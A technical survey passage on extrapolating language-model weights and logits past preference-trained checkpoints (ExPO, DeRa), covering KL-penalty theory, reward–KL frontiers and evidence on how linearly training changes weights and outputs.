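If extrapolation only reproduced the effect of more training, then ordinary ways of training harder should reach the same reward. In the 2024 version of their paper, Zheng and colleagues tried this with the same 20% of the preference data, either raising the learning rate above the default of 5 × 10⁻⁷ or training for more than one epoch.

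Both changes raised the trained model's reward somewhat, but not to the level of the best extrapolated model from the default run. When Zheng and colleagues extrapolated from these more heavily trained models, the peak rewards were also lower than the peak from the default run.

The peaks are lower, so the extra training must have turned Δθ toward a worse direction. If it had only moved the weights further along the same line, the peak would have come at a smaller α but kept its height. The paper suggests that the cause is overfitting, in which the model learns incidental features of the preferred answers, especially their length. As evidence, it reports that these models began to write longer answers at small values of α, with no noticeable improvement in reward.

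Repeating the same data isn't the same as training on more of it, but the runs with fresh data show a similar pattern. The following rewards are on the development set:

| Share of the preference data | Trained model | Best extrapolated model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.13 | 4.79 |
| 10% | 3.59 | 5.82 |
| 20% | 4.37 | 6.08 |
| 40% | 5.30 | 5.80 |

The trained models improve with every increase in data, while the extrapolated ones are best at 20%. Two kinds of error seem to explain this. With 5% of the data, Δθ reflects the noise in a few batches, which extrapolation amplifies. With 40%, the noise averages out better, but any bias in the data has had more time to affect the weights. Reasoning models also peak and then decline as the extrapolation step grows, which *Linear Dynamics* attributes to the long step amplifying errors in the estimated direction.

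In the 2025 version, Zheng and colleagues also compared optimizers, and they list the optimizer among the key factors in how well ExPO works, along with data quality and training hyperparameters. The optimizer doesn't appear in the first-order formula, but it helps determine Δθ. Plain gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. AdamW, which they used by default, divides each gradient by a running estimate of its usual size, so a weight with small but consistent gradients can move as far as one with large gradients. Two optimizers can therefore produce models of similar quality through different weight changes, which may not extrapolate equally well.

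The ablations suggest that extrapolation does more than reach the end of the training run sooner. The extrapolated 20% model has a higher reward than the fully trained one, and it was extrapolated along a direction that full training had partly moved away from. The method also looks less automatic, because an extra epoch that improves the trained model can make it a worse starting point for extrapolation.

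### Adding up the gradients along the step

A tangent uses the slope at one point. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models*, instead add up slopes along the whole step. For any smooth loss L,

L(θ1 + αΔθ) − L(θ1) = α ∫₀¹ ∇L(θ1 + tαΔθ) · Δθ dt.

This is the fundamental theorem of calculus, and it holds for a step of any length. To compute it, they replace the integral with a Riemann sum, an average over C equally spaced points:

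L(θ1 + αΔθ) − L(θ1) ≈ (α/C) Σ ∇L(θ1 + (c/C)αΔθ) · Δθ, for c = 0, 1, …, C − 1.

With C = 1, this is the 2024 first-order approximation, written for a loss to reduce instead of a quality to increase. Tang and colleagues use C = 5, so they measure the gradient at the aligned model and again after 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the step. If the sum is negative, the step reduces the loss.

Five points give a much better estimate than one, but a small bias remains. If the curve is a parabola, the sum includes only four-fifths of the curvature, because it samples the start of each interval and never the end of the step. The estimated best α is then 25% too large.

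Tang and colleagues computed this sum for zephyr-7b-dpo, using gradients of the DPO loss on UltraFeedback. As α increased from zero, the sum first became more negative, then rose above zero. The DPO loss therefore has its own best α, and past some larger value, extrapolation makes the loss higher than at θ1.

The measurement showed that the DPO loss was still falling in the direction of Δθ at θ1, which the 2024 derivation had to assume. The formula alone doesn't explain ExPO, because it applies equally to a step in a random direction. The measurement also helps to choose between two reasons for a positive slope at θ1. If training had converged and only the KL penalty held the policy back, the reward would still be rising at θ1, but the DPO loss would be flat because it includes that penalty. The loss was still falling, so this run stopped before it had finished optimizing its own objective.

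A lower DPO loss is weaker evidence of better answers, though. The loss on a pair falls as the margin between the preferred and rejected answers grows. A model that already ranks most pairs correctly can therefore reduce its loss by exaggerating every margin, even if the text it writes doesn't improve.

### Different scores, different peaks

Each score has its own slope and curvature along the line, so for the same Δθ, extrapolation can work better on one test and interpolation on another. Tang and colleagues examined this with LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, varying α from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Negative values of α are interpolations, and α = −1 is the model from which the weight change starts. Interpolation did better than extrapolation on most of their eight tests, which included mathematics, coding, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning. The exception was IFEval, which tests whether a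 model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. Extrapolation improved that score significantly. With Qwen2-7B and Mistral-7B, the better choice for a given test sometimes differed between the two models.

Tang and colleagues conclude that extrapolation is not the key to ExPO's success, and that the sign of the gradient sum should decide which way to move. This is mathematically right and agrees with the table of three cases. But it is an imperfect test of ExPO, because they measure the weight change from the pretrained model, whereas ExPO measures it from the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint. Their weight change therefore includes both supervised fine-tuning and preference training.

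In Zephyr-7b-dpo, supervised fine-tuning moved the weights about 28 times as far as DPO did, so a line from the base model through the DPO model runs almost entirely in the direction of supervised fine-tuning. Extending that line by α = 0.1 would move the weights nearly three times as far as DPO did, and would mostly exaggerate the imitation of example answers. If LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct is similar, the result is mainly about supervised fine-tuning and means that this stage had overshot on most of the eight tests.

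A more controlled comparison supports that reading. In *OPDArena*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained five pretrained Qwen models on the same mathematics problems by different methods, including supervised fine-tuning on reference solutions and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which rewards a model's own correct answers. They then scored models at positions from γ = 0 to γ = 2 along each weight change, on five mathematics tests and seven tests of other abilities.

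In runs where training had improved mathematics, any positions where both averages beat the trained model's lay between the endpoints for supervised fine-tuning and beyond the trained model for RLVR. By definition, the mathematics score at these positions is higher than at γ = 1. So in the runs that had such a position, supervised fine-tuning had moved the model past its peak even in mathematics, the subject it was trained on, while RLVR had stopped before the peak.

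The two directions also affected other abilities differently. Along the supervised direction, losses on other tasks grew quickly past γ = 1, while along the RLVR direction scores on those tasks stayed near the pretrained model's. Before any rescaling, supervised fine-tuning raised Qwen3-4B's mathematics average by 14.9 points and lowered its average on other tasks by 2.9, while RLVR raised the two averages by 10.0 and 0.7 points.

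Xu and colleagues add that the learning rate and the stage of training can shift these positions. This fits the dependence on d in the quadratic model, and it is a reason not to treat their result as a rule about methods. A short supervised run may leave room for extrapolation, as the gains from extending the second epoch in *EpiCoDe* suggest, and a long enough RLVR run should leave none. None of these runs used human preferences, so they apply to preference training only by analogy, though RLVR resembles online RLHF in that both train on the model's own answers.

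### Pairs of models that do not extrapolate

Zheng and colleagues also applied the formula to pairs of models outside the usual sequence of supervised fine-tuning followed by preference training. In the 2024 version they tried four such pairs with α from 0.1 to 0.5, and none improved in reward on the development set.

The worst result came from two releases of Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 and v0.2, which were fine-tuned from different base models. Extrapolating from the first through the second easily caused the model to collapse. The assumption that Δθ is a small, meaningful change fails here. The weights can be subtracted because the layouts match, but a given weight need not play the same role in both models. Zheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the absence of mode connectivity. Two trained models have linear mode connectivity if models on the straight line between them perform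 no worse than the endpoints would suggest. Without it, even the midpoint may not work, and a tangent at either end can't predict performance along the rest of the line.

The second pair consisted of a pretrained model, Mistral-7B-v0.1, and its fine-tuned version, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1. Extrapolation still lowered the reward, even though one model was trained from the other. Zheng and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning doesn't optimize for human preference, so its weight change doesn't point toward higher ω. That can't be quite right if the fine-tuned model gives better answers than the pretrained one, as it presumably does. The middle case of the quadratic model fits better. Fine-tuning raises ω for most of the way, but it trains the model to match a set of example answers, and there is no reason for ω to keep rising past that target. Supervised fine-tuning also typically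 moves the weights a long way, which makes the problem worse by leaving more room for curvature. Xu and colleagues extrapolated successfully from pretrained models after RLVR, so a pretrained starting point isn't a problem in itself.

The remaining two pairs each shared a base model. OpenChat-3.5 and its later release, OpenChat-3.5-0106, came from separate training runs. Gemma-7B-it and Gemma-1.1-7B-it may have as well, but Google has not disclosed whether they started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint. The argument assumes that training led from θ0 to θ1. This assumption fails when two models are trained separately from a common ancestor, because the difference between their weights is then the second model's change from the ancestor minus the first's, and no training process followed that path. This is the case mentioned earlier, in which ω may peak between the two models.

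The OpenChat pair is a particularly clean example because each model works well as a starting model. Starling-7b-alpha was trained from OpenChat-3.5 with online RLHF, and starling-7b-beta from OpenChat-3.5-0106. ExPO improved both Starling models in the test on twelve models, so the failure in extrapolating between the two OpenChat models comes from the direction between them rather than from either checkpoint.

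A single evaluation at γ = 0.5, midway between the two models, could detect many such cases in advance. If the score follows a parabola, the midpoint scores higher than the second model whenever the peak lies before γ = 0.75. The test would therefore detect a peak well inside the segment, but not one just short of θ1.

The 2025 version reports another failure, Storm-7B, which was trained with an iterative form of DPO that penalizes length. Unrelated weights or a missing training path can't explain this failure, because preference training did produce the model. Iterative training can't be the obstacle either, since snorkel-7b-iter and llama3-8b-iter both gained from ExPO. The assumption that most likely failed is that ω was still rising at θ1. Several rounds of training on new answers may have already produced the improvement that ExPO gives other models, and a longer step would not improve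 a model at or past its peak.

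## Extrapolation as weaker regularization toward the starting model

ExPO raised the scores of all five online RLHF models in the test on twelve models, even though a model trained to convergence seems, by definition, to have nothing left to gain along Δθ. Storm-7B may have been in that position. RLHF maximizes E[r] − β · KL, and the gradient of this objective is zero at a maximum, so no small step from θ1 should improve it.

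Perhaps none of the five had converged. But extrapolation could have helped even if they had, because at the optimum the slopes of the reward and the penalty only have to balance:

∇E[r] = β ∇KL, and therefore ∇E[r] · Δθ = β ∇KL · Δθ.

So at θ1, the reward is still rising along Δθ if the KL divergence is also rising. The divergence rises overall from zero at θ0 to a positive value at θ1, so the argument fails only if the divergence has started to fall by θ1.

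A short step past θ1 raises the reward in proportion to α and lowers the training objective in proportion to α². Preference scores leave out the penalty for moving away from the starting model, so they reflect the higher reward but not the larger penalty. On this account, extrapolation makes the model slightly worse on the objective its developers chose but better on the same objective with a smaller β.

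### The exact result for output probabilities

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, made this exact for output probabilities. Ignore the network for now, and let the policy be any probability distribution over answers. If π0 is the starting policy, the objective has a single maximum,

π1(y|x) = π0(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The short proof in *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) rewrites the objective as a KL divergence. Divided by β, the objective equals log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π1), which is largest when π is π1.

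Ideal training therefore multiplies each answer's probability by exp(r/β), up to a constant. Anyone who has both policies can recover that factor from the ratio π1/π0 without knowing the reward. Raising the ratio to the power γ gives

πγ(y|x) ∝ π0(y|x) · [π1(y|x) / π0(y|x)]^γ ∝ π0(y|x) · exp(γ r(x, y)/β),

which is the optimum for a penalty of strength β/γ. With γ = 2 the penalty is half as strong, and with γ = 0.5 it is twice as strong. In logarithms, the formula is log πγ = (1 − γ) log π0 + γ log π1 + constant, which is ExPO's formula with log-probabilities in place of weights.

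The same formula shows how fast the reward rises. As γ increases, log πγ(y|x) changes at the rate (r(x, y) − Eγ[r])/β, where Eγ is the average under πγ. Averaging the reward against these changes gives

d Eγ[r] / dγ = Varγ(r) / β.

A variance can't be negative, so the expected reward keeps rising at γ = 1 and beyond, as long as the policy still gives some probability to answers with different rewards.

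For example, suppose β = 1 and a prompt has three possible responses, with starting probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2.

| γ | Penalty β/γ | Probabilities | Expected reward | KL from the starting policy | Objective at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.33, 0.32, 0.35 | 1.03 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 | 1.03 |
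| 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.09, 0.23, 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.63 | 0.97 |

The last column comes from unrounded figures. The objective peaks at γ = 1, as it must, while the expected reward continues to rise. The variance of the reward at γ = 1 is 0.59, so a tangent there would give a gain of 0.29 from the last half-step, compared with the actual gain of 0.25.

The KL divergence rises at the rate γ · Varγ(r)/β², so each additional unit of reward adds γ/β units of divergence. The first half-step adds 0.33 to the reward and 0.08 to the divergence, whereas the last adds 0.25 and 0.31. Extrapolating past the trained model therefore always adds more divergence per unit of reward than its developers chose to accept.

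As γ grows, the policy in the formula concentrates on the highest-reward answer, and the expected reward levels off at 2 instead of falling. Weaker regularization can therefore explain why a step past θ1 helps, but the collapse at large α needs another explanation.

### The same result for weights

ExPO multiplies a change in weights, and a power of a probability ratio is a different operation. The two coincide under a pair of local approximations. Let δ be the distance moved from θ0, as a vector, and g the gradient of the expected reward at θ0. Replace the reward with its tangent. The KL divergence has its minimum at θ0 and therefore no slope there, so its first nonzero term is quadratic. The objective becomes, up to a constant,

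gᵀδ − (β/2) δᵀFδ,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the output distribution responds to a change of weights in each direction. Setting the gradient to zero gives g = βFδ, so the optimum is

Δθ = F⁻¹g / β.

Changing β changes the length of Δθ but not its direction. Replacing β with β/γ multiplies Δθ by γ, so θ0 + γΔθ is the optimum for β/γ. If the approximations hold and training converged, ExPO with α = 0.5 produces the same model as retraining with a penalty two-thirds as strong.

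We can check the approximations by giving the example one weight θ, which multiplies each starting probability by exp(θr) before renormalizing. The approximate reward gain over the starting policy is 0.61 at γ = 1 and 0.92 at γ = 1.5, while the exact gains are 0.65 and 0.90. The approximate KL divergences are 0.31 and 0.69, while the exact values are 0.32 and 0.63. The result is harder to apply to a real network because it also requires the network's log-probabilities to change almost linearly with its weights.

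In this approximation, the reward gain is proportional to γ and the KL divergence to γ², so the gain grows as the square root of the divergence. Liu and colleagues cite earlier RLHF experiments that found this relationship.

A large network has many directions in weight space that barely affect its outputs, so F has no proper inverse, and F⁻¹g means a solution within the directions that do affect them. Training can also move the weights along the other directions, which neither the reward nor the penalty constrains. That movement is harmless near θ0, but ExPO amplifies it too, and it may become harmful over a longer step.

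### From ideal policies to real models

Language models generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and nobody can compute Z(x), which is a sum over all possible answers. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the power γ to each next-token distribution separately. A model gives every possible next token a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. Their method, DeRa, runs both models and samples from

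softmax[(1 − γ) h0 + γ h1],

where h0 and h1 are the two models' logits. This doubles the memory and the time needed to generate text.

Applying the power token by token isn't the same as applying it to whole answers. Suppose every answer begins with token A or token B, A has only one ending, and B has a good ending and a bad one. The starting model gives A a probability of 0.5 and each of B's endings 0.25. Training leaves A at 0.5 and moves B's good ending to 0.4 and its bad ending to 0.1. At γ = 2, the exact formula raises the good ending to 0.54 and lowers A to 0.42. The token-by-token version leaves A and B at 0.5, because both models give the first token the same probabilities. It sharpens only the choice after B, which raises the good ending to 0.47. The exact version makes B more likely because the policy is now better at choosing an ending after B, an effect that can't be calculated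 from the next-token probabilities alone. The two versions are identical at γ = 0 and γ = 1.

Training is also imperfect, and extrapolation magnifies its errors. If training leaves log π1 wrong by ε for some answer, the extrapolated log-probability is wrong by γε before normalization. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves a related bound for combining policies that each had their own reward. If every policy's log-probabilities are within ε of the ideal ones, the combination falls short of the optimum by at most 2e^C · ε, where C limits how far the policies are from the starting one. The bound covers interpolation but not extrapolation, because it assumes non-negative weights that sum to one.

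Shi and colleagues also show that combining models' weights is less well justified than combining their logits. For KL-penalized policies, they prove that averaging the weights can miss the optimum for the combined reward. Averaging weights is equivalent to averaging logits if the policies differ only in a final linear layer, because the logits are then linear in the weights that changed. In one experiment, they combined two DPO models with coefficients of 5 and -4. Combining the logits still produced coherent text, but combining the weights produced a single repeated word. This is a harsher test than ExPO, since neither model was the other's starting point and the step was far longer than ExPO's usual 0.1 to 0.5.

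In all these formulas, r is the training reward, and a smaller effective β moves the policy toward answers for which that reward is less reliable.

### Extrapolating against retraining

If the account is right, extrapolating from a model trained with penalty β should give much the same result as retraining with β/γ. Liu and colleagues made that comparison for logits. They trained the language model T5-Large to summarize Reddit posts by reinforcement learning with β = 0.1. They applied DeRa to it with γ from 0.5 to 10, and trained new models with the matching penalties, from 0.2 down to 0.01. They used PaLM 2, a larger model, to judge summaries of 1,000 posts.

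The extrapolated and retrained models generally had similar win rates, even for γ above 1. In both cases, some weaker penalties won more comparisons than β = 0.1, so that penalty had been too strong. Liu and colleagues also counted how often a model gave the human-preferred summary a higher average log-probability than the rejected one. On this measure, the extrapolated and retrained models were close at small γ but moved apart as γ grew. The win rates are still good evidence that extrapolating logits resembles weakening the penalty, at least for a small model on a narrow task.

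When the summarizer was aligned with DPO instead, the best γ was below 1, so that model had been regularized too weakly. There is thus no general reason for the best γ to be above 1. It depends on whether the developers' β was too large or too small for the score being measured.

Liu and colleagues combined the logits of Zephyr-7b-beta with those of its starting model, for γ from 0 to 2, and found that γ = 1 gave close to the best MT-Bench score. ExPO's search chose α = 0.1 for the same model and raised its MT-Bench score by only 0.04. Both results suggest that the model's regularization was about right for MT-Bench. Because the scores were nearly as high at γ = 0.5, Liu and colleagues retrained the model with β = 0.2. The retrained model scored 7.23, compared with 7.37 for the original, and kept more of the starting model's mathematical ability. They also combined the weights of Zephyr-7b-beta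 and its starting model instead of their logits, which worked but performed somewhat worse.

DeRa also breaks down at large γ. When PaLM 2 had to rewrite lists of arguments as prose without adding claims, γ = 2 reduced the invented material, but at γ = 5 the model copied the arguments word for word and became incoherent. DeRa doesn't change any weights, so ExPO's collapse at large α may not come entirely from moving the weights too far. Multiplying errors in the log-probabilities can do similar damage.

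In *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025) tested logit extrapolation on more recent models. They added one layer at the bottom of each model, trained only that layer with DPO, and combined the logits with and without it. The table gives win rates at γ = 1, 1.5 and 2 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 mostly technical queries. The judge for both was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so these AlpacaEval figures aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

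| Base model | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.0%, 17.3%, 21.8% | 11.5%, 12.7%, 12.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 24.4%, 29.8%, 34.3% | 20.5%, 22.0%, 20.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8%, 16.3%, 15.3% | 9.1%, 8.6%, 7.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1%, 50.8%, 50.3% | 25.7%, 30.7%, 31.0% |

Extrapolating to γ = 1.5 improved seven of the eight scores. The drawbacks were clearest for Qwen2.5-7B. Between γ = 1 and γ = 2, its grade for the second turn of MT-Bench conversations fell from 6.70 to 5.58, and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 72.7% to 65.5%.

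Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned every layer of the same models with DPO, trying several learning rates and values of β and keeping the best. The resulting Llama3.1-8B model had a 26.2% win rate on Arena-Hard, well below the 34.3% with extrapolation. If an overly strong penalty were the only thing limiting these models, tuning β should have recovered most of the difference, unless the search didn't include small enough values.

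### Training methods without a penalty

Some preference-training methods don't use the starting model in their loss, which gives a sharper test. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) introduces one such method and compares it with several others, all trained from the same Mistral and LLaMA-3 checkpoints. SimPO's implicit reward is β times the answer's average log-probability per token. Training pushes the preferred answer's reward above the rejected answer's by a set margin. Here β scales the reward and doesn't hold the policy near the starting model.

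Zheng and colleagues applied ExPO to seven of these methods, searching α from 0.1 to 0.5. The table combines their rewards on the UltraFeedback development set with the loss functions that Meng and colleagues list.

| Method | Starting model in the loss | Mistral: reward before and after (best α) | LLaMA-3: reward before and after (best α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | no | 4.71 → 4.73 (0.1) | 3.02 → 3.15 (0.5) |
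| SLiC-HF | no | 4.90 → 5.16 (0.4) | 4.06 → 4.68 (0.5) |
| CPO | no | 4.86 → 5.01 (0.3) | 4.04 → 4.75 (0.5) |
| SimPO | no | 5.88 → 5.95 (0.1) | 4.89 → 5.21 (0.4) |
| IPO | yes | 4.97 → 5.44 (0.5) | 4.75 → 4.86 (0.3) |
| KTO | yes | 3.84, no gain | 4.48 → 4.67 (0.4) |
| R-DPO | yes | 5.53 → 5.73 (0.3) | 4.25 → 4.64 (0.5) |

ExPO can't work only by weakening an explicit penalty toward the starting model θ0, because the first four methods have no such penalty and still gained in all eight cases. The one failure came from KTO, which does use the starting model. The sizes of the gains don't consistently support the penalty explanation either. Methods with the starting model in the loss gained more on average on Mistral (0.22 against 0.13, counting KTO as zero) but less on LLaMA-3 (0.23 against 0.45). Some of these differences are small, and each comes from a single trained model.

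A weaker version of the account still holds. Meng and colleagues found that SimPO stays close to its starting model anyway, and they credit a small learning rate, varied preference data and the tendency of large models to learn from new data without forgetting. A run that starts at θ0 and takes a few hundred small steps will end near θ0 whatever its loss. RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO also have a term that rewards imitating the preferred answers, which restrains the policy but pulls it toward the dataset instead of toward θ0. These effects can all be called implicit regularization, but they provide no β for γ to divide, so the account reduces to little more than early stopping.

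Early stopping may matter more than β even in DPO, whose loss includes the starting model. The loss on a single labelled pair has no minimum, because a larger margin always lowers it. Unless gradients from other pairs oppose this increase, the number and size of the training steps determine the final model.

Zheng and colleagues' controlled runs support this reading. If β set the limit, runs with the same β should have the same best γ once they converge. Instead, the best α fell from 8.0 after 10% of the steps to 0.3 after the full run. When only the optimizer changed, the best α after training on 20% of the data was 0.4 with RMSprop, 2.5 with AdamW and 15 with AdaGrad. AdaGrad's model had the lowest reward before extrapolation, 3.42, and the highest after it, 6.25. These runs had evidently not reached the optimum that the derivation assumes. Tang and colleagues likewise found that the DPO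 loss of zephyr-7b-dpo was still falling at θ1.

### How far training falls short of the optimum

In RLHF with a separate reward model, the penalty has a more direct role, and researchers can measure how well training balances it against the reward. The reward–KL frontier consists of the policies with the highest possible expected reward at each KL divergence from the starting model. The optimal policy for each penalty strength β lies on this frontier, and weakening the penalty moves the optimum along it to a higher reward and a larger divergence.

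In practice, researchers trace a curve like this by repeating the training with different penalties. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) did so for its own algorithm and for PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, and the two curves nearly coincided. This may mean that both had reached the frontier.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, calculated where the frontier actually is. They prove that the optimal policy's reward gain is exactly

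β · [KL(π1 ‖ π0) + KL(π0 ‖ π1)].

In the three-response example, this is 0.32 + 0.33 = 0.65, the difference between 0.70 and 1.35. One can also estimate the gain without training, by sampling many answers from the starting model and weighting each by exp(r/β). The weighted average reward estimates what the optimal policy would earn.

They used 10,000 samples per prompt to estimate the frontier for a 1-billion-parameter summarizer and for a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained to give safe answers. Models trained with PPO, DPO and GRPO (a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt) all fell well below the frontier at every divergence tested, even after an extensive search over training settings. Best-of-N sampling, which generates N answers and returns the one with the highest reward, came close to the frontier at every divergence, but it needed nearly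 10,000 answers per prompt at the largest divergences.

So these trained models aren't the π1 of the derivation. If a model is below the frontier, its reward can increase either through a larger KL divergence from the starting model, as a weaker penalty would allow, or at the same divergence.

Two other papers from 2026 show that the second kind of improvement can be achieved and that lowering β doesn't necessarily achieve it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) studies reference resets, in which the current policy periodically replaces the starting model in the KL penalty. If each round reaches its optimum, the first multiplies the starting probabilities by exp(r/β), the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and after k rounds the policy is the optimum for β/k. In this ideal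 case, resets are realignment with γ = k, carried out by training.

Yet the two routes gave different models. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter summarizer with one reward model and evaluated it with another, which stood in for true preferences. GRPO with a fixed reference model and a carefully tuned β won 62.2% of comparisons with reference summaries, while GRPO with resets won 78.1%. No choice of β matched the resets on the evaluation reward. Resets improved three of the four models they tested by 8 to 16 percentage points, but didn't improve the fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the gains to continuing to train after the reward levels off, which leads to flatter regions of weight space where the reward model is more accurate. Resets also take many more training steps, so the two methods didn't get equal amounts of training.

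Resets might also help explain the result for Storm-7B, which went through three rounds of iterative DPO. If each round used the previous round's model as its reference, the final penalty would ideally be a third of the nominal one, leaving less room for ExPO to improve the model. But that alone wouldn't cause the model's severe collapse at α = 0.1.

*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu et al., 2026) moves the reference gradually. Its method penalizes divergence from both the starting policy and the current one, which is equivalent to a single penalty toward a mixture of the two in log-probabilities. If the starting policy has weight w in that mixture and training converges, the current policy's contribution cancels, and the result is again the optimum for a weaker penalty toward the starting policy, wβ. In practice, however, the method earned more reward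 than standard PPO at the same KL divergence, and its lead grew with the divergence. Its two variants beat PPO in 58.5% and 60.4% of direct comparisons on helpfulness.

A similar measurement could determine which kind of improvement ExPO provides. One would train models with several values of β, then plot reward against KL divergence for both these models and the extrapolated ones. If extrapolation only weakens the penalty, the extrapolated models should lie on the same curve as the models trained with different values of β. Extrapolated models above that curve would have improved in a way that lowering β does not achieve.

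## Why model outputs change almost linearly with the weights

The argument that treats extrapolation as a weaker KL penalty is exact for output probabilities. It carries over to weights only if a model's log-probabilities change almost linearly as its weights move along the line. Researchers have reported several kinds of near-linear behavior in trained language models, and readers can easily mistake evidence of one kind for evidence of another.

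### Four claims about linearity

Let θt be the weights after t training steps.

| Claim | What is linear | What relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear objective | ω(θ0 + γΔθ), as γ changes | the first-order argument for ExPO |
| Straight training path | the weights θt, as t changes | forecasting later checkpoints from earlier ones |
| Steady output drift | the log-probabilities under θt, as t changes | forecasting later policies by extrapolating logits |
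| Linear response | the log-probabilities under θ0 + γΔθ, as γ changes | treating ExPO as a weaker KL penalty |

A straight training path and a linear response together make the outputs drift steadily, but the claims are otherwise largely independent. A linear response doesn't make the objective linear. In the earlier example with three responses, the log-probabilities were exactly linear in γ apart from a shared constant, yet successive half-steps raised the expected reward by 0.33, 0.32 and 0.25. ExPO doesn't need a fully linear objective, as long as ω is still rising at θ1. It also doesn't need a straight training path, because it uses only the line through the two endpoints, whatever route training took between them.

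### The lazy regime

A linear response is what one would expect in the lazy regime, in which training changes the weights so little that the model's outputs stay close to their tangent at θ0. For the logit h of token y after text x,

h(x, y; θ0 + γΔθ) ≈ h(x, y; θ0) + γ ∇h(x, y; θ0) · Δθ.

The right-hand side is linear in γ, though it can depend on the text x in a complicated way. The gradient ∇h describes how each weight affects the output. In the lazy regime, training uses these effects but hardly changes them, which is why it is called lazy.

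The toy model with two weights shows what the formula leaves out. Suppose its output is the product of the weights, as if they formed two layers in a row. With θ0 = (1.00, −0.50) and Δθ = (0.04, −0.08), the output is

(1.00 + 0.04γ)(−0.50 − 0.08γ) = −0.50 − 0.10γ − 0.0032γ².

The quadratic term is 3% as large as the linear term at γ = 1 and 5% at γ = 1.5, so outputs would change almost linearly over ExPO's usual steps. At γ = 9, which corresponds to the α = 8 that worked best after 10% of a DPO run, the quadratic term would be 29% as large as the linear term.

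In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues looked for the same term in a real transformer. They studied RLVR, where a program checks the answers. A linear layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, and training changes both, because the input comes from earlier layers that are also learning. If both change linearly with t, the layer's output is

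(W0 + tΔW)(x0 + tΔx) = W0x0 + t(ΔW x0 + W0Δx) + t² ΔWΔx.

In the layer presented as representative, the quadratic term was small for every sample. Most of the change in output came from W0Δx, the old weights acting on a changed input, so small adjustments accumulate from layer to layer. The small quadratic term supports a nearly linear response but doesn't establish one for the whole network, which also has nonlinear functions between its linear layers.

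Even if the logits are linear, the log-probabilities can't all be linear, because the probabilities must sum to one. If every log-probability followed a straight line through its values at θ0 and θ1, the probabilities would sum to more than one beyond θ1. The softmax corrects this by lowering all the log-probabilities for a given context by the same amount, which leaves their differences linear.

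### How straight the training path is

Wang and colleagues also measured how weights and outputs change over time. They took checkpoints from each run and, for every weight that changed, fitted a straight line to its value as a function of the training step. They measured each fit by its R², the share of the variation across checkpoints that the line accounts for, which is 1 for a perfect fit.

To measure the outputs, they had the base model write 64 solutions to each competition mathematics problem in a set, then computed the log-probability that each checkpoint assigned to every token in those solutions. Using the same texts for every checkpoint separates changes in the probabilities a model assigns from changes in the text it generates.

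They describe 13 settings, and their detailed results cover twelve RLVR runs and one supervised fine-tuning run. The models have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. Seven of the runs show the range:

| Training run | Learning rate | Median R², weights | Median R², token log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, GRPO | 10⁻⁶ | 0.845 | 0.831 |
| Same model, GRPO, higher learning rate | 10⁻⁵ | 0.835 | 0.783 |
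| Same model, REINFORCE++ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.732 | 0.758 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GRPO | 10⁻⁶ | 0.774 | 0.743 |
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 10⁻⁶ | 0.868 | 0.829 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, GRPO on instruction following | 10⁻⁶ | 0.811 | 0.826 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, supervised fine-tuning | 10⁻³ | 0.426 | 0.344 |

In all twelve RLVR runs, the median R² was above 0.7 for both weights and tokens. However, depending on the run, 18% to 30% of the weights and 27% to 40% of the tokens had an R² of 0.7 or less. The tokens whose probabilities changed most also tended to change most linearly. Many of them were words that organize an argument, such as "wait" and "but", while the log-probabilities of routine arithmetic hardly changed.

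The gap between RLVR and supervised fine-tuning is large, but the supervised run also used a different dataset and a learning rate a thousand times higher than most of the RLVR runs. A model that learns quickly and then levels off will have a low R² even if it keeps moving in one direction.

### How much a high R² proves

A straight line can also fit a random walk fairly well. In *Pitfalls in the use of Time as an Explanatory Variable in Regression*, Nelson and Kang (1983) studied random walks without drift, whose steps are independent and favor no direction. Regressing such a walk on time gives an R² of about 0.44, however long the series is. They also found that conventional tests for a trend are strongly biased toward finding one where none exists.

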